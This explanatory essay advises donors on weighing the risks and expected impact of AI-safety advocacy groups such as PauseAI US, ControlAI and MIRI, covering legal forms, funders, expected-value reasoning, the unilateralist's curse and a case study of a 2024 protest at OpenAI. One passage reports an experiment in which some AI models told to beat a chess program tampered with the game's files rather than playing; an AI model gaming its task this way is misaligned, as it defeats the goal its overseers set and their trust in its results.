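# How donors should weigh the downside risks of AI-safety advocacy organisations against their expected impact

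## What do AI-safety advocacy groups do, and who pays for them?

AI-safety advocacy organisations try to change what the public or policymakers think and do about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. They organise marches, brief legislators, publish books and run letter campaigns. Most depend on donations. Some donors count these groups among the best places to give, while others think certain groups, especially PauseAI US, mislead people or discredit the wider field, and that donating to them may leave the world worse off.

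Most of these groups are concerned with existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. Several companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at nearly every intellectual task. Engineers train these systems on data rather than writing their behaviour line by line, so nobody can yet reliably check what aims a system has picked up or how it will act once it can resist correction. A system with the wrong aims and enough ability might take control from people and keep it. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, also includes dangers from human misuse, such as biological weapons and cyberwarfare. Individual estimates of the probability of such a catastrophe, known in the field as P(doom), range from below 1% to above 90%.

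Donors who want to reduce the risk from AI fund three kinds of work. Technical researchers look for ways to make AI systems safe, for example by studying what happens inside them or building controls around them. Policy researchers work out which laws and agreements would help. Advocates try to persuade governments, companies and voters to adopt them. Michael Dickens, a researcher who surveyed the field for the think tank Rethink Priorities, estimates that advocacy and similar work receive less than a tenth as much funding as research. He also cites a count of LinkedIn profiles that found about three AI-governance researchers for every advocate. Both figures are rough, and they don't settle whether donors should fund advocacy.

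### The kinds of advocacy

PauseAI is the best-known grassroots group. Joep Meindertsma founded it in 2023, and it now has national groups in more than 15 countries, which run their own work but share a name and a set of messages. It demands an international treaty to pause development of the most capable general-purpose AI. In February 2026 it helped organise a march of about 300 people in London, which it describes as the largest AI-safety protest so far. Its leaders argue that politicians who already accept the danger will not act until voters press them, and say a member of the European Parliament told them this.

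PauseAI US is separate from the international body, which people often call PauseAI Global to distinguish the two. PauseAI US has its own leadership, under Holly Elmore, and its own approach. It trains volunteers to lobby their own representatives, and reports 194 meetings with lawmakers and more than 5,000 calls and emails. The shared name matters to donors because criticism of one organisation easily spreads to the other.

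Stop AI goes further than either. Its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, and police have arrested some of them for it. Such disruption is meant to force attention to the issue, but it also annoys people whom a permitted march would not disturb.

Other groups work mainly through legislators. ControlAI, which began in Britain, wants an international ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its staff write to lawmakers who have often never heard of the risk, brief them in person and ask them to support the campaign publicly. After a year of this, ControlAI reported a coalition of over 110 British lawmakers and two parliamentary debates, with a staff of fewer than 15. It also runs a tool in the United States for writing to elected officials, and says citizens have used it to send more than 195,000 messages. Encode, an American group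 that grew out of a youth movement, concentrates on particular bills. It co-sponsored SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the legislature passed in 2024 but the governor vetoed.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) addresses the public through books and the press. According to Campos and Schiff, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 to speed up the arrival of human-level AI, and it turned to the dangers of AI in 2005. It did technical research for most of its history, but its main public statement is now *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Palisade Research sets up experiments in which AI systems do alarming things and shows the results to officials and journalists. In one experiment, some models told to beat a strong chess program tampered with the game's files instead of playing. This work is both research and advocacy, so a donor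 may reasonably judge it by the standards of both.

Political action committees (PACs) raise money to influence elections. The largest group on the safety side is Public First Action, which has several affiliated PACs. According to The Texas Tribune (2026), its priorities include preserving US states' power to regulate AI, protecting whistleblowers and requiring developers of advanced AI to tell the authorities what they are doing. Technology investors back its main opponent, Leading the Future, which criticises regulation it thinks would stifle innovation and wants one national framework instead of separate state laws.

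### Legal forms

A group's legal form determines how it may use a gift and what the donor gets in return. Four forms matter in the United States.

| Form | Tax deduction for the donor | What the group may do | Are donors' names public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) charity | Yes | Education and research; limited lobbying; no support for or opposition to candidates | Usually not |
| 501(c)(4) social welfare organisation | No | Unlimited lobbying for its cause; some election work, if that is not its main activity | Usually not |
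| Traditional PAC | No | Gifts to candidates, within legal limits; a person may give it at most $5,000 a year | Yes, above a small sum |
| Super PAC | No | Unlimited election spending, independent of the candidates; no cap on gifts to it | Yes, above a small sum |

PauseAI US is a 501(c)(3) charity, although lobbying is central to its work. A charity that opts for the tax code's spending test may spend up to 20% of its first $500,000 of yearly spending on lobbying, and up to a quarter of that allowance on urging the general public to contact legislators. Under this test, PauseAI US's projected 2026 budget of $440,000 would allow about $88,000 for lobbying, of which up to $22,000 could go to appeals to the public. The test doesn't count unpaid volunteers' hours, so a group that relies on volunteers can do a good deal of lobbying while funded by tax-deductible gifts.

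Many organisations run a 501(c)(3) and a 501(c)(4) side by side, and donors choose between them. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) and does not publish its donors' names. Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, disclosed a $20 million gift to the group, which it restricted to public education about AI policy. Only US citizens and permanent residents can donate to political action committees (PACs).

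PauseAI Global is a Dutch foundation, and PauseAI has had Dutch charitable tax status since February 2024. Dutch taxpayers can deduct their gifts to it, but Americans who give to it directly generally cannot.

### The funders and how they choose

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is the largest funder in the field. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), it has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, though that total also covers global health, animal welfare and other causes. Its own staff investigate applicants and decide on grants. It has funded a great deal of AI-safety research, including through a $36 million grant to Redwood Research, a technical laboratory. It has also made large grants to Americans for Responsible Innovation,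 a lobbying group in Washington.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. A small panel of outside recommenders rates the applications, and their ratings determine most of the grants. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who has served on the panel three times, says Tallinn set the fund up this way largely so that people who met him would have no reason to ask him for money. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) also warns that recommenders have too little time to investigate every promising applicant properly. A grant from the fund is a good sign about a group, but donors should not treat either a grant or a refusal as the result of an audit. In 2024 PauseAI US received several of the fund's "speculation grants", which individual grantmakers award quickly ahead of the main round, but nothing in the main round. The decision surprised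 the group and left it with money only until the end of that year (PauseAI US, 2024).

The Future of Life Institute both campaigns and funds other groups. It organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest AI models, and much of its wealth comes from one gift by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. It has been more willing than most funders to pay for protest groups. PauseAI announced funding from the institute in 2025 and advertised four paid posts as a result. In May 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) listed a $200,000 grant to the American group, a little under half of that group's projected budget for the year.

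Founders Pledge serves entrepreneurs who promise to give away part of what they earn from selling their companies. Its researchers recommend charities to them and manage funds on their behalf. Manifund is a crowdfunding site where projects post their plans and budgets, and anyone can comment or donate. It can also act as a fiscal sponsor, a charity that accepts tax-deductible gifts for a project without charitable status. PauseAI US raised $100,000 there, enough to fund it for more than a third of 2025, and closed the page once it had its own 501(c)(3) status.

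Individual donors matter more to advocacy than these institutions might suggest, partly because they can give to PACs and foundations cannot. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave $1 million to a super PAC that supports AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, July 2026). Mowshowitz advises smaller donors to give where they know something that large funders do not. He argues that the obvious opportunities have probably been funded already, and that those remaining include groups that others considered and declined. A donor who hears that an advocacy group is short of funds needs to find out whether the large funders overlooked it or turned it down.

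### How much money there is

The sums differ enormously between kinds of group. PauseAI Global says it has run on less than $600,000 in total since 2023. In mid-2026 it expected to run out of money in October, and it told donors it needed $300,000 a year to survive, about $1 million to grow as planned and $3.5 million to expand on every front. ControlAI has asked for about $50 million a year. Vael Gates (2026) argues in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that grassroots groups are very short of both 501(c)(3) and 501(c)(4) money. Most of the groups in that survey wrote their own entries.

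Groups working in electoral politics raise far more money. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, including $20 million in ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The $80 million total is over 130 times what PauseAI Global has ever spent. Its rival Leading the Future reported raising $125 million by the end of 2025. However, Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, found in its filings that it had spent only $28.4 million by mid-October 2026 and took in no new donations in the third quarter. Newer safety PACs were still adding money in the same weeks, and one of them, Tomorrow Together, announced $4 million of spending. The rivalry has also led to political attacks on the safety side's donors.

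Much more funding may be on the way. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their holdings, worth $112 billion at the listing price, and the company plans to put 5% of its shares, about $75 billion, into a public benefit fund. Pollard cites an estimate that the wealth of the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects roughly $40 billion a year. Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that this projection depends on OpenAI listing as well.

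Only part of this money will go to AI safety, and less to advocacy. Global health and animal charities are preparing for the same donors. Many Anthropic employees also cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some employees give through donor-advised funds, accounts from which a donor recommends grants after taking the tax deduction. Money in these accounts cannot go to a PAC and seldom reaches a 501(c)(4), so it is more likely to go to research institutes and charities than to lobbyists.

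The money also depends on the industry the campaigners want to restrain. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, although he and Tuna moved that stake into a nonprofit in 2025. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) suspects that both Moskovitz and Tallinn are heavily exposed to AI, and asks how likely the leading companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One respondent put the chance above 10%. A campaign that halted frontier development would presumably reduce the wealth of the donors who fund such campaigns.

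### Why results are hard to count

Donors who hesitate to fund these groups fear deception, reputational damage and counterproductive campaigns. Deception means that a group wins support with claims it knows or should know are misleading. Reputational damage arises when one group's conduct makes politicians, journalists or scientists trust everyone else in AI safety less. A counterproductive campaign moves opinion, policy or AI development in the opposite direction to the one intended. Even Dickens, who favours more advocacy, believes that much past advocacy backfired because it encouraged people to build AI by telling them how important it would be.

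Donors cannot tell from the figures that groups publish whether the good outweighs such harms. The figures count activity, such as meetings, messages and signatures, rather than its effects, and most come from the groups themselves. Even a clear victory is hard to credit to a particular group. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and PauseAI notes that its volunteers, among others, had contacted their senators. The margin was so wide that the Senate would very probably have struck the moratorium without those volunteers.

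A harmful campaign can even improve a group's count. An exaggerated appeal may well bring in more emails than an accurate one, while the resulting loss of trust falls on other organisations and appears in no annual report. Groups also get little feedback on which strategies work because some of the dangers may appear only in the future, a difficulty that Campos and Schiff regard as peculiar to this field. A group can therefore meet all its targets for the year without knowing whether it has made a catastrophe less likely.

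## How can a possible harm be put into an estimate of impact?

A donor can weigh a gift's possible harm against its possible benefit by giving each a probability and a size. The expected impact of the gift is then:

(chance of success × benefit) − (chance of harm × size of harm)

The estimate is an average over possible outcomes, and it may not match any of them. Benefit and harm are both changes from what would have happened without the gift. If another funder would have paid for the same campaign anyway, the donor deserves little credit or blame for how it turns out. The donor should also compare the estimate with the best other use of the money, because a gift that does some good can still be a poor choice.

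Suppose an advocacy group has a 10% chance of winning a law worth 100 units, where a unit is some fixed reduction in existential risk. If its campaign goes wrong, it will do 60 units of harm. The donor's best alternative, perhaps a research group, has an expected impact of 5 units. The chance of success adds 10 units to the estimate for the advocacy group, and the possible harm subtracts 60 units multiplied by its probability.

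| Chance of harm | Expected impact | Compared with the alternative, worth 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 − 3 = 7 | Better |
| About 8.3% | 10 − 5 = 5 | Equal |
| 10% | 10 − 6 = 4 | Worse, but still better than no gift |
| About 16.7% | 10 − 10 = 0 | Worse, and no better than no gift |
| 20% | 10 − 12 = −2 | Worse, and worse than no gift |

"Risky", "not the best gift" and "net-negative" are therefore separate judgements. With a 5% chance of harm, the group is risky, but the donor should still fund it. At 10%, it does more good than harm on average, but the money would do more good at the research group. It becomes net-negative only above 16.7%, when the donor would do better to keep the money. A donor who thinks a group is merely second best can just give elsewhere, but one who thinks it is net-negative also has a reason to warn other donors.

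The right choice in this example changes between a 5% and a 10% chance of harm, and nobody can estimate the chance of a political backfire that precisely. The size of the harm is just as uncertain. If it were 120 units instead of 60, the group would fall behind the alternative at about a 4.2% chance of harm and become net-negative at about 8.3%. A commenter on Abraham Rowe's *Expected value maximization hides a lot of important details* recommends sensitivity analysis, which means changing each estimate within reasonable limits to see whether the decision changes. If it does, the donor should either check that estimate much more carefully or choose something else.

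The formula applies to a single gift, not to the whole group. A group that already has enough money to survive will take most of its risks whether or not one more person donates. A further $5,000 might pay for more volunteer training, or for a publicity campaign that its staff would otherwise have dropped. These two uses could have very different expected impacts, even if everyone agreed about the group's overall record.

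### Harm to other groups

Much of the harm feared by critics of advocacy would fall on other organisations. Harm or benefit that one group's conduct brings to others in the same field is called spillover. In the example, the 60 units of harm might consist of 10 units lost by the group itself and 2 units lost by each of 25 other groups. A donor who looked only at the group's own work would count just the first 10 units. With a 10% chance of harm, that donor would estimate the gift's impact at 9 units instead of 4 and wrongly prefer it to the alternative.

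Spillover probably becomes more important as the field grows. If there were 50 other groups, each with the same amount to lose, the spillover would double to 100 units while the benefit of the law stayed the same. A donor who expects a lot of new money to enter AI safety should therefore give the risk of a scandal more weight than the offending group's size alone would justify.

Some spillover helps other groups. A noisy campaign may get an issue onto the agenda and make a quieter group's proposals look moderate. A donor who counts the harm a group does to others should also count these benefits. Both are hard to observe, since a legislator who decides against a meeting seldom explains why. The damage also depends on what people already think of the field, so one more exaggeration will do less harm among officials who have already heard plenty.

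### What "net-negative" means

In late 2024 Michael Dickens reviewed 28 organisations and published his donation plans on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with donors who try to do the most good they can. He planned to give $30,000 to PauseAI US. Mikhail Samin, who runs the AI Safety and Governance Fund and was seeking donations for it, replied that PauseAI was likely to do more harm than good, and PauseAI US especially so. Samin thought this mainly because he believed the group was willing to deceive people.

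Another commenter objected that "net-negative" is a high bar. If catastrophe is very likely and there is little time left, doing nothing is extremely dangerous, and a group would have to do a lot of damage to make matters worse. The commenter also thought that people on the forum often say "net-negative" when they mean only that an action had some bad effect. Samin answered that nobody was recommending inaction. In Samin's view, manipulation tends to backfire, so a movement that lies to win a pause makes survival less likely.

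The claim about the high bar is right that if P(doom) is 90%, a campaign can raise it by at most 10 percentage points but could lower it by up to 90. But those limits don't determine which change is more likely. Suppose a campaign has a 2% chance of lowering P(doom) by one point and a 3% chance of raising it by one point. On average it raises P(doom) by 0.01 points, whether P(doom) started at 90% or at 30%. The 10-point limit would matter only if a campaign could plausibly do that much damage, which is very unlikely for a protest group with a budget of a few hundred thousand dollars.

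A better version of the argument assumes that a campaign changes the odds of catastrophe by some factor, but it does not help small groups much either. At a P(doom) of 90%, the odds are 9 to 1. Halving them lowers P(doom) by about 8.2 points, to 81.8%, while doubling them raises it by only about 4.7 points, to 94.7%. A bold campaign that was equally likely to halve or double the odds would therefore be worth running. The advantage nearly disappears for an effect of realistic size, because a 1% change in the odds moves P(doom) by about 0.09 points in either direction.

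The commenter was right that refusing to fund a group does not make anyone safe. The formula already allows for this, because it measures harm against the world as it would be without the gift, including all its dangers. But a donor who turns down PauseAI US can give the money to someone else.

Samin's reply also requires numbers that Samin did not supply. Whether manipulation makes survival less likely depends on how often people discover it, how much less they then believe other groups, and how much the campaign achieves in the meantime. Even PauseAI accepts that the danger is real. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, it lists among the strongest objections to its work that a mass movement could drift or polarise and end up doing more harm than good.

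The phrase "likely to be net-negative" can mean either that a group will probably turn out to have done harm or that its expected (average) impact is below zero. One can be true without the other. Rowe gives an example with ten equally likely outcomes. Six make the world worse by 1 unit, three change nothing and one makes it better by 7. This action has a 60% chance of doing harm but an expected impact of +0.1. Conversely, a group with a 10% chance of gaining 100 units and a 1% chance of losing 2,000 has an expected impact of −10, although there is a 99% chance that it will do no harm. Donors who argue about whether a group is net-negative should say which meaning they intend. Here, "net-negative" always refers to expected impact.

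### The unilateralist's curse

Donors can together fund too many harmful groups even if each of them is careful. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers cases in which any one of several people can carry out a plan without the others' agreement. The person who most overestimates the plan's value is the most likely to act. Bad plans therefore go ahead too often, even if everyone means well and is as likely to underestimate a plan as to overestimate it. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, who had a dozen or two rabbits brought from England to Australia in 1859, partly for hunting. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

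In this model, each person's estimate of a plan is its true value, V, plus a random error. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no greater than x. If V is negative, the chance that a given person wrongly thinks the plan is good is 1 − F(−V). If N people judge independently, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − F(−V)^N.

Suppose a group's true value is −1, and donors' errors in estimating it follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A donor will wrongly approve the group if the error is greater than 1, which happens about 16% of the time. With four independent donors, the chance that at least one approves is about 50%. With ten, it is about 82%. A good group does not have a similar problem, because it needs only one donor to recognise its value.

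Real giving only partly matches this model. One small gift seldom decides whether a group exists, so the curse matters most where a single funder can keep a group going. The Future of Life Institute's large grant to PauseAI US comes fairly close to that. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's process partly fits the model too, because an application that one recommender likes very much can receive money even if the others dislike it. This is a good way to find unusual projects that a committee would reject, but it also gives the most optimistic recommender a great deal of influence.

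Donors' errors are also not independent, because many donors read the same forum posts and take advice from the same few grantmakers. If ten donors made exactly the same error, the chance that they would fund a harmful group would be 16%, the same as for one donor, so their agreement would provide no more evidence than a single opinion.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies, including sharing information and reasoning before deciding. Where that isn't practical, people can ask what they should believe about a plan if everyone else who could have acted has declined, which usually means demanding a margin of safety. Under the paper's assumptions, which include plans that are as likely to be bad as good, two people should each act only if their own estimate of the plan's value is above 0.54, and four people only if it is above 1.

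If all ten donors in the example add a margin of safety by giving only when their estimate is above 1, the chance that at least one funds the group worth −1 falls from 82% to about 21%. A group worth +1 would still almost certainly find a backer. Following a majority vote would work even better, with only about a 0.2% chance that six or more of the ten would approve the harmful group. Donors who can't hold a vote can try to imagine its result. They can keep their own view of the group but hold back from acting on it if few others share it.

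#### When any donor can block a group

The same mathematics applies when any one person can stop a good plan. Bostrom and colleagues mention the United Nations Security Council, where each permanent member can veto a resolution that the others support. If a group's true value is +1, about one donor in six will wrongly judge it harmful. If ten independent donors each have a veto, the chance that at least one will use it is about 82%.

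Donors rarely hold a formal veto, but one donor's refusal can have nearly the same effect if a project needs several funders at once or if that donor supplies a large enough share of the field's money. A public accusation can also have this effect if other donors avoid any group that someone has called harmful. With enough critics, most good groups will eventually meet one who thinks they are dangerous. For example, two recommenders at the Survival and Flourishing Fund rated Samin's own project positively in 2024, but another feared that it would swamp the effective altruism movement with people unfamiliar with its ideas.

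A donor considering an advocacy group should therefore find out whether other potential funders have declined or a single critic is holding up the money. If everyone else has declined, the remaining donor should suspect that their own estimate of the group's impact is too high. A lone critic blocking a group that many people support should suspect that their estimate is too low. The donor should also find out why the others declined. Dickens, for example, treated funding from Coefficient Giving as weak to moderate evidence against a policy group, because he thought the funder avoided the strategies he considered most effective. Another commenter found it strange to count a respected funder's approval against a group. This evidence made little difference to Dickens's choices, because he could look directly at what the groups were doing.

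#### Is the curse really a problem?

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people who act alone have done far more good than harm. Its examples include Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. People already face strong pressures to conform, including loyalty to friends and fear of losing work or funding, so a rule favouring conformity would hold back progress even further. The essay recommends that people who want to stop a project argue about its specific harms.

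Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought leaking them would be wrong. They accept that their principle might have done more harm than good if people had always followed it, but suspect that successful rebels are easier to remember than failed ones. They think the curse could be real and still have been useful in the past, if it offset too much deference to authority.

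The model also fits AI safety imperfectly because it assumes that everyone wants the same thing and that they differ only because of random errors. Some of those who decline to fund a protest group do so because they disagree about strategy, or because they have investments or friendships in the AI industry. Their refusals are therefore weaker evidence than the model implies. The objection to vague warnings is also fair, and a donor who hears that a group "has downside risks" should ask what could happen and how likely it is. But the basic problem remains that the most optimistic donor decides whether a group is funded. A donor who is nearly alone in supporting a group should want a specific reason to think that the others are mistaken, rather than a general one such as "they are too timid", which could be given in almost any case.

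### How much should a donor mind doing harm?

Two donors can agree on every estimate and still choose differently, because one wants the largest expected impact and the other wants to be confident of not doing harm. Rowe is uneasy about the first approach. If two actions have the same expected impact, but one has a 20% chance of doing harm and the other has none, it seems strange not to prefer the safe one. Presumably the safe one should still be preferred if the risky one has a very slightly higher expected impact. Rowe thinks that much work on AI risk may be a gamble of this kind. A research project could have a high chance of speeding up AI development slightly and a small chance of greatly reducing the danger. Its expected impact would be positive even though it would most likely make the world slightly worse.

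Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* separates several attitudes that people call risk aversion. Some people especially want to avoid the worst outcomes, which often favours work on existential risk because extinction is among them. Others are averse to the possibility that their own actions will do no good or cause harm, which is called difference-making risk aversion. A donor with this attitude will be wary of advocacy even if it is the best way to prevent extinction, since most campaigns fail and some backfire.

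#### The case against playing safe

*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) argues that difference-making risk aversion conflicts with benevolence, in the sense of wanting the world to be better. One of its examples depends on a fair coin toss. The numbers below show how good the world will be in that example, with a small bonus set at 1.

| | Heads | Tails |
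|---|---|---|
| No gift | 10 | 0 |
| Gift A | 20 | 10 |
| Gift B | 10 | 21 |

Suppose the world will be worth 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Gift A adds 10 either way, while gift B adds nothing on heads and 21 on tails. A donor who dislikes the risk of achieving nothing may well choose A. But A leaves the world with an even chance of being worth 10 or 20, while B leaves it with an even chance of being worth 10 or 21. B is at least as likely as A to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach 21, so B stochastically dominates A. Someone who cared only about how the world turns out would choose B.

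A similar choice could arise in AI policy. A group that prepares emergency legislation may achieve nothing if governments are already acting sensibly, and a great deal if they are not. A donor who wants a guaranteed result will undervalue the group, because it fails in the situations where its work is least needed.

Greaves and colleagues also show that cautious donors can defeat one another's aims. Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project that saves two lives but does a small amount of harm, or a risky one that saves either four lives or none. The risky projects are linked so that exactly one will succeed. If both donors choose the risky project, they are certain to save four lives between them, as they would with two safe projects, but without the harm that each safe project does. Yet each may choose the safe project because he worries about personally achieving nothing. Donors who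 fund groups with ties to rival political parties could face a similar problem if one of the groups is bound to have access to the next government.

The same problem can arise when the probabilities are unknown. Many people would rather bet on an urn that holds 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, a preference known as ambiguity aversion. The chance that a protest will backfire is like the unknown urn because there is little data to estimate it from. Greaves and colleagues construct a case in which two donors both avoid the unknown urn, even though they would have saved more lives for certain if both had chosen it.

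They suspect that many cautious donors really want their own lives to be meaningful. A donor whose gift makes no difference may feel that the sacrifice was for nothing. They think this is a poor reason for caution in someone who aims to help others. *Better difference-making views* makes a related complaint about people who refuse to do harm even when the harm would lead to better results overall, and compares this to keeping one's hands clean.

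#### The case against simply maximising

These arguments are strong against donors who claim to care only about results, but weaker against those who think causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Greaves and colleagues leave room for moral reasons other than benevolence. A donor can coherently refuse to fund deception because it wrongs the people deceived, whatever its expected impact, but should not then present the refusal as a calculation of what does the most good. People also disagree about whether rationality requires maximising an average. In *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving*, the philosopher Lara Buchak examines how donors should give if it is also reasonable to avoid risk.

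A further, practical objection is that people who make long-shot bets tend to overestimate them. One commenter on Rowe's post wanted to see more such bets succeed before believing the claimed averages. Another replied that donors should lower the inflated estimates and then go on maximising. This is right in principle, but donors seldom know how much to lower them. A donor who demands a comfortable margin over the alternative may therefore be sensibly correcting for error rather than irrationally fearing harm.

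The usual defence of maximising expected impact is that many people are making such bets, so the successes will outweigh the failures. How many bets this takes depends on the odds. Rowe's gamble does harm 60% of the time and has an average outcome of +0.1. A hundred independent attempts at it would leave the world better off only about 65% of the time. A thousand would do so about 91% of the time, but there are nowhere near a thousand independent campaigns on AI risk. With better odds, fewer bets are needed. A small donor who funds something unlike what everyone else is funding can reasonably accept more risk than a foundation whose mistakes nobody else will offset.

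Cautious donors may also find the risk of doing harm harder to avoid than they hope. If Rowe is right about research, moving money from a protest group to a laboratory replaces one risk of harm with another. Splitting the money among several advocacy groups reduces the risk less than splitting it among unrelated charities would, because a scandal at one group can damage the others. A donor who supports five advocacy groups may see them all lose access to the same legislators at once.

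## When is misleading messaging a reason not to fund a group?

Samin's belief that PauseAI US is willing to deceive people rests mainly on a protest outside OpenAI's offices in San Francisco on 12 February 2024. The protest announcement is still online, and both sides published long accounts soon afterwards. They agree about most of what happened, but disagree about what readers would have taken the announcement to mean and what Holly Elmore, who led the protest, understood when she sent it out.

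### The protest at OpenAI

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy for ChatGPT and its other public services listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples of banned activity with a high risk of physical harm. That day the company removed the words about military use. The new policy still told users not to harm people and ruled out developing or using weapons, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). OpenAI first said it had rewritten the policy to make it clearer. It later added that it wanted to be able to discuss national security work that fitted its mission.

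Within a week the public knew roughly what that work was. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024) reported that the company was developing open-source cybersecurity software with the Defense Department and had held early talks about preventing suicide among veterans. Stars and Stripes (2024) noted that Anna Makanju, the OpenAI vice president who disclosed these projects, gave no further details.

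Elmore had already planned a general protest against OpenAI with No AGI, a small group run by Sam Kirchner. PauseAI US confirmed in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* that it was the main organiser. When the military story broke, Elmore based the protest's "small ask" on it, meaning a limited, topical demand that gives journalists a reason to come. The "big ask" was to pause AI, as at all PauseAI US protests.

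While drafting the press release, Elmore quoted from OpenAI's charter, which sets out the company's mission, and then began calling the usage policy the "charter" as well. As a result, she accused OpenAI of changing its founding commitments when it had changed only the rules for its users. Volunteers who proofread the text missed the error, and it spread to other publicity.

Samin says that at the end of January he warned Elmore about a different problem. She had written that OpenAI would be taking the Pentagon as a client, and he told her that people who didn't know the background might think OpenAI was helping with military attacks. He suggested saying instead that OpenAI was working on cybersecurity, and that nothing in its governance would stop it from working on weapons. Elmore says she found his criticisms confusing. She thought he wanted more detail than a short announcement could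 hold, and that he was arguing that cybersecurity work was harmless, which didn't matter to her because she objected to any military client.

When Elmore discovered the "charter" error, she spent hours tracking down where it had appeared. She corrected the announcement, added a note admitting the mistake and told the protesters' group chat that changing a usage policy was much less serious than changing a charter. She kept the military theme, and the corrected event page (PauseAI, 2024) invites people to tell OpenAI to "Stop working with the Pentagon!" The page describes the deleted words about warfare and reports that OpenAI would be taking the Pentagon as a client, but it does not mention cybersecurity, veterans or the remaining ban on weapons.

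Dozens of people came. Elmore told reporters that she wanted an indefinite global pause and would be very happy if OpenAI ended its relationship with the military, according to VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office opposing military AI and AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Some of the coverage, such as The Decoder's *Pause AI and No AGI activists protest against AGI outside OpenAI office*, included what the announcement had left out: the Pentagon work was reportedly on cybersecurity, and the protesters were mainly worried about AGI.

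### False, misleading or deceptive?

A statement may be accurate word for word and still mislead readers into believing something untrue. Deception also requires intent, which means the author wants readers to get the wrong idea, or expects them to and goes ahead anyway.

The claim about the charter was false, as Elmore agrees. The claim about the client was technically true, as Samin accepts, but he says it misled people in a way that made them more likely to attend. He says that a housemate lost interest in going after learning what the work was, and that some protesters felt deceived when they found out. Three or four pro-Palestinian activists came to oppose military uses of AI that might help Israel, and Samin thinks they might have stayed away if they had known more.

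Samin proposed a test, which is that people should become more likely to support a protest as they learn more about its subject. In this case they became less likely to. The test is useful for anyone writing publicity, but a strict version would fail many honest campaigns, since almost any cause loses a few supporters once they hear the complications. Samin's evidence also comes from a handful of people he happened to talk to.

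A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum tried to judge the flyer by its text alone, imagining a reader who knew almost nothing about AI safety and later learned what the Pentagon work involved. The commenter thought this reader would find the flyer significantly misleading and probably stop listening to the organisation. The flyer left out detail, and it moved straight from a deleted rule about warfare to the news about the Pentagon, so readers would connect the two. The commenter thought this was true whether the first sentence said "charter" or "usage policy", but declined to call the flyer deceptive because that would require a judgement about its author's state of mind.

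Elmore accepted that she had communicated badly. She thought that she and her proofreaders knew the subject too well to see how a newcomer would read the text, and said it had not occurred to her that people would assume the work involved combat or weapons. She says she had mentioned in other communications that the ban on weapons remained. She also said the announcement's accusation of hypocrisy made sense only if OpenAI had changed its charter, and that she would have removed it if she had not been rushing to correct a single word. She has consistently denied meaning to mislead anyone.

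Samin first wrote that the community as a whole had put out a misleading message and that he was not accusing Elmore personally of trying to deceive people, although he couldn't rule it out. He later thought it more likely that she had known the message was misleading. By the end of 2024 he was telling donors that PauseAI was "fine with using deception to achieve their goals".

The January warning is the best evidence for that accusation, but it doesn't show that Elmore knew unless she understood it. Dickens had to read Samin's published objection twice to follow it, so a misunderstanding is quite plausible. By Elmore's own account, though, she considered including more detail and decided there wasn't enough space, so the omission was not a slip of the pen like "charter". Adding "for cybersecurity work" would have taken three words. The public record fits a careless decision after a warning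 better than a plan to deceive.

#### Did OpenAI break a promise?

The announcement argued that nobody can trust a company that revises its ethical boundaries when they become inconvenient. Samin replied that the usage policy had never been such a boundary, because it bound users of OpenAI's public services, and the company could always have made a separate agreement with the Pentagon. Another commenter compared the policy to the limit on automated requests at a website they help run. The owners sometimes exempt a user from the limit, and nobody thinks they have broken a promise. The dates lend Samin's reading some support, since Stars and Stripes reports that OpenAI joined a cybersecurity contest led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in August 2023, five months before it dropped the ban.

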